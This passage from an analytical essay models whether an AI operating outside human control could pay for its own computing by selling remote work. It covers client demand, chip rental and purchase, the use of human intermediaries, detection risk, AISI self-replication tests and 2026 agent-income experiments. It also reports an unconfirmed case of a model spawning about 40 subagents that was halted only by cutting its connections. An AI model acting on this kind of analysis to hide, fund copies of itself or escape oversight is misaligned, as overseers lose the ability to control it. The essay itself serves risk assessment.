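If the AI spent its $27 million on computing in the fifth month, it would have to sell $242 million worth of work. That is more than half of what clients spend in a month on Upwork and Fiverr together (own calculation). It would need enough clients to employ 32,000 people full time, up from 12 four months earlier. Selling that much in a narrow market would also lower wages, but the AI would first have to find the buyers.

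Suppose instead that the AI gains ten clients a month, keeps them all, and does one full-time copy's work for each. Each client brings in about $5,200 a month after fees and computing costs. In the second month, the AI has almost four times as much money as it needs for computing. From then on, its income grows by the same amount each month, however much money it has. After a year it has 120 clients and $4 million. It reaches $27 million after 32 months instead of four months (own calculations).

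Clients also leave. If a tenth of them leave each month, the total never rises above 100, because at that point the AI loses ten clients a month, as many as it wins. Its net income then levels off at about $6 million a year. If every ten clients bring in one more each month through recommendations, these gains offset the losses and growth becomes steady again. The AI could also spend its idle money on advertising or lower its prices, but both reduce R.

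A compounding estimate therefore also needs to account for how much work the AI can sell. Each month, the AI can use only as many copies as it can both afford and find paid work for. With a return of 7.2, client demand becomes the limit almost immediately, while with a return of 1.05, the AI may stay short of money for years.

### Buying chips instead of renting them

In *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, Shulman put the price of an H100 chip at about $30,000 and the pay of a skilled worker at $100 an hour. At that rate, 300 hours of work pay for another chip. He made the same comparison on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023, where he said that a chip would earn back its cost within a few weeks.

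His example assumes that one H100 does the work of one person, since it has roughly the computing power of a human brain, and that clients accept and pay for every hour. The table replaces these assumptions with the inputs used here. It leaves out the cost of electricity, the server and the building.

| Case | Earned per chip-hour | Time to earn $30,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Shulman's example | $100 | 12.5 days |
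| Favourable, 1 chip-hour per hour of work | $36 | 35 days |
| Favourable, 2.5 chip-hours per hour of work | $14.40 | 87 days |
| Contractor, 2 chip-hours per hour of work | $4 | 10 months |

(Own calculations. The last two rows assume that the whole running cost is rent at $2 per chip-hour.)

An AI that buys chips grows more slowly than one that rents them, even though buying is cheaper in the long run. An H100 costs as much as about 20 months of rent at $2 an hour, so a buyer starts with far fewer chips. In the third row, a purchased chip earns 35% of its price each month, so the AI's money doubles in a little over two months instead of 11 days. An AI starting with $10,000 couldn't buy a single H100.

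The advantage of renting disappears when margins are thin. If each dollar of rent returns only $1.05, renting and buying both yield about 5% a month (own calculation). Owning also avoids rent increases, although the chips lose value as better ones appear. But chips need a building, power and people to install them, so an AI that works only from a computer would need human help to own any.

Shulman distinguishes the financial return on a chip from the time it takes to produce more chips. A single buyer can double its stock in weeks by taking chips that others would have bought, but the world's stock can double only as fast as factories can make chips, and prices rise if factories have to expand quickly. He gives the example of TSMC, the largest manufacturer of advanced chips. In 2022 it had revenue of about $70 billion and owned plant and equipment worth about $100 billion. If TSMC had to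 recover the whole $100 billion from one year's sales, its prices would have to rise about 2.4-fold. If the price of an H100 rose that much, the chip would still pay for itself in about a month if it earned $100 an hour, but would take two years at the contractor's $4 an hour (own calculations).

### Next to what AI companies spend

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, according to Epoch AI. $27 million would cover less than five hours of that spending. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of one data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of another. $27 million would cover about 16 hours of that rent. At $2 an hour per H100, it would rent about 18,000 chips for a month, or 0.1% of those in operation at the end of 2025 (own calculations).

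These companies keep growing while the AI tries to catch up. If OpenAI's spending continued to triple each year, it would grow by 9.6% a month, and an AI with a return of 1.05 would fall further behind every month. An AI with a return of 2 would match OpenAI's spending after 21 months, and one with a return of 7.2 would match it after seven months (own calculations). Both estimates assume that clients buy everything the AI offers.

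Actual companies have grown much more slowly than that. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, or 49% a month. Epoch AI notes that even the company's tenfold growth in 2025 was faster than any company of its size had achieved. A tiny business can easily grow faster in percentage terms, because a few new clients are enough to double it. But an estimate in which a hidden seller grows by 620% a month still needs a very good explanation, since Anthropic managed 49% with a famous product and billions of dollars from investors.

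### Earning without a legal identity

An AI isn't a legal person, so it can't open a bank account or sign an enforceable contract in its own name. Banks and payment companies have to verify their customers' identities, and freelance marketplaces check those of sellers. The AI therefore needs a person or company to act as an intermediary with most of its clients. That intermediary may want a share of the income, lose interest, report the AI or keep all the money.

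If a helper takes 20% of the pay left after other fees, the favourable return drops from 7.2 to 5.8 times the money spent in each round, and $10,000 grows to $11 million in four rounds instead of $27 million. The contractor return drops from 2 to 1.6 times, and $10,000 grows to $66,000 instead of $160,000. If the helper kept more than half of the contractor's pay, the AI would lose money in every round (own calculations).

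The need for references slows the AI down most at the beginning. A seller without reviews has to start with small, badly paid jobs, so early rounds are likely to have a lower return and a longer delay than later ones. The model uses the same return throughout, so it overestimates the AI's early growth.

A larger business is also easier to notice. An account that delivers the work of a hundred people stands out on a marketplace for individuals. An AI that sold $242 million of work a month would have annual sales of $2.9 billion, not much less than clients spent on Upwork in all of 2024. Tax authorities, auditors and large clients would want to know who owned such a supplier. So would the cloud companies renting it 18,000 chips, since orders of that size usually involve negotiations and a credit check.

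Losing an account can end the business. If all the money is in one account and there is a 20% chance each month that someone closes it, the AI has a 41% chance of lasting four months and a 7% chance of lasting a year (own calculation; the 20% is illustrative). Average growth across all possible outcomes would still be rapid because the few successes are so large, but the typical outcome is failure.

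### What tests of self-replication have found

AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, tests whether models have the skills needed to copy themselves across the internet and keep running. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* from December 2025 gives combined results for 11 of these tests. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

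The models did best on simplified versions of the early steps, getting money and computing power. They did worse at installing themselves on new machines and keeping access to them. AISI concludes that they are "currently unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions," where a model would have to complete several steps in sequence without anyone noticing. If each of four steps worked 60% of the time, the whole sequence would work 13% of the time (own calculation). Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that AISI has so far found no evidence that models try to replicate spontaneously.

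The tests come from AISI's *RepliBench*, which divides self-replication into 20 kinds of task. AISI tested seven leading models on the original version in early 2025. The best model had more than a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of the 20 kinds of task, and on nine when AISI used the hardest variants. This is a low bar, because a model that succeeds on only 7% of single attempts would meet it (own calculation), and in the real world a failed attempt might alert someone.

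All seven models failed the identity check completely. AISI inferred that they would have great difficulty using the ordinary financial system without human help, though it expected later models to do better on this test.

Even a perfect score would be weak evidence about R. The money test in *RepliBench* measured whether a model could persuade simulated people to give it money, not whether clients would accept its work at a price above its running cost. AISI tested component skills in a controlled setting. It argues that a model without them probably couldn't replicate, but doesn't claim that a model with all of them could. The results are more than a year old, and models have improved greatly since.

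### Agents that have tried to pay their own way

Several experiments in 2026 gave AI agents a budget and let them look for income. The best documented took place on iLands, a platform where agents stop running when they run out of tokens. By the autumn, people had created about 80,000 active agents there. In September, a 12-day-old agent called Pip wrote to Henry Shevlin, a philosopher who works on AI at the University of Cambridge and Google DeepMind. It asked for small paid jobs and said it had enough funds to run for about two and a half months.

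Shevlin posted the email on X. According to Newmoney's *Πράκτορες AI αναζητούν εργασία*, a Greek article based partly on the platform's own account, one reader gave Pip $20 worth of work, and another paid it $50 to describe what it is like to be an AI agent. SMARTmania's *AI agent chtěl začít vydělávat*, a Czech article, says that Shevlin paid the $50. Either way, Pip earned money for its upkeep, but largely because its email was a novelty. Other researchers have since complained of floods of similar requests, so later agents are less likely to get the same response. People can also top up an agent's tokens, which makes it hard to tell how many agents cover their costs from their earnings.

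A less reliable claim comes from a developer who told several models that their owner had died. According to his account in OhmyNews's *'사용자 사망' 알리자, AI가 가장 먼저 한 행동*, one model, Gemini 4 Neon, started about 40 subordinate agents and won roughly $5 in online competitions within 30 hours. Nobody has confirmed this. If it is true, the agents together earned about 17 cents an hour, which almost certainly didn't cover their computing costs. The developer's own software let the model schedule its work and change its code, and he says he stopped it by cutting its internet and cloud connections.

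Agents with a whole business to run have earned even less. Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* describes an agent that had a working iPhone app, $350, its own computer and unlimited tokens for a day. It made some useful changes to the app, then spent most of the day looking for a way to reach customers. The app gained five users and no revenue. The agent's balance fell by about $100, but the experimenters put the total loss at $447. If the difference was the cost of computing, it comes to about $1.08 per million tokens the agent read (own calculation), a plausible price for mostly cached text.

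In Running Unattended's *A business with nobody at the desk*, an AI agent had 60 days to turn $100 into $10,000. A person had already opened the bank accounts. At the end of the second day, the agent had 24 visitors and no sales. It had also found another AI that sold similar products and still reported no revenue after about 200 days.

The project closest to the reinvestment model is Automaton, from February 2026. Its agents pay for their own servers from a cryptocurrency wallet, shut down when the wallet is empty and can use profits to fund copies of themselves. Pplware's *Até onde pode ir uma IA com uma carteira de criptomoedas* describes the design but reports no earnings, so it doesn't show that any agent's return was above 1.

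An AI paid in cryptocurrency wouldn't need a bank account, but few buyers of ordinary remote work pay that way. AgentMarketIndex's *How AI agent services make money* tracks services that agents can call and pay for automatically. At list prices, the use of 96,056 such services was worth $74,931 in the 30 days to early December 2026, or 78 cents per service (own calculation). The index is unaudited, and it multiplies calls by list prices instead of counting payments, so actual income may be lower. Some of that income also goes to people, who run many of the services. To sell $242 million of work a month, an AI would need a market about 3,000 times as large.

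All these agents fall well short of human-level AI, so their poor results don't rule out that better ones could support themselves. Still, the businesses failed at finding paying customers, the step where the reinvestment model is weakest.

### The dispute over speed

Karnofsky, who expects rapid growth, thinks AIs could start with even a modest amount of property safe from shutdown, where they could make money, buy more computing power and eventually build factories. Shulman's 300 hours is the best-known number in support of fast growth. *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* is a fictional scenario in which about 100,000 AIs operate without human control by November 2026, and 70% of them try to earn an income. The number of agents on iLands is close to the scenario's total, but they run on the servers of a company that can switch them off.

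Shulman was describing an economy in which anyone can put human-level AI to work, so his argument also applies to the AI's rivals. If a chip earns back its price in two weeks, every company with a similar model will want more chips. These companies can also grow faster than their own earnings allow. In an excerpt in *Carl Shulman on AI takeover mechanisms and more*, he says that investors who see capital doubling in a short time will lend to AI companies or buy shares in them. A hidden AI can't raise money this way. High returns would therefore help it grow, but its share of the economy would shrink.

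He also argues that returns to computing have been lower in the past because computers could do only a small part of the economy's work. Each time the amount of computing doubled, the computer industry's revenue grew by perhaps a fifth of a doubling. He expects this to rise to a full doubling or more once AI can replace people in nearly every task. An AI that can do only remote work would be somewhere in between, since more bookkeeping is of limited use without more of everything else.

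Access to chips is the other main reason to expect slow growth. The largest developers reserve capacity years ahead, and their share is rising. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's AI computing and quadruple their capacity each year, while the world total triples. Within five years they use about 80%. The fifth left for other users would still be 60 times what they have today, because the world total would have tripled five times (own calculation). Epoch doubts that such growth can continue without a transformed economy.

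None of this matters much for a few thousand copies, because they need a tiny fraction of the chips on the market and would take too little business for any rival to notice. A hundred million copies, the scale at which Karnofsky's argument becomes frightening, would cost $1 trillion a year to run at $5 an hour and would need several times as many chips as were in operation at the end of 2025. An AI can't reach that size by renting spare capacity, so it would have to outbid the largest companies in the world for chips, either now or after factories have made more.

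The case for slow growth is weaker if the leading AI companies slow down, which is the "dry tinder" situation that worries Karnofsky. An AI that escaped control would then have little competition for servers, and returns would stay high because few other copies would be selling the same work. But governments that could make those companies slow down could probably also track who rents large numbers of chips. Finding every copy would be harder than restraining a few known companies, so an AI might survive under such controls for a long time without being able to grow.
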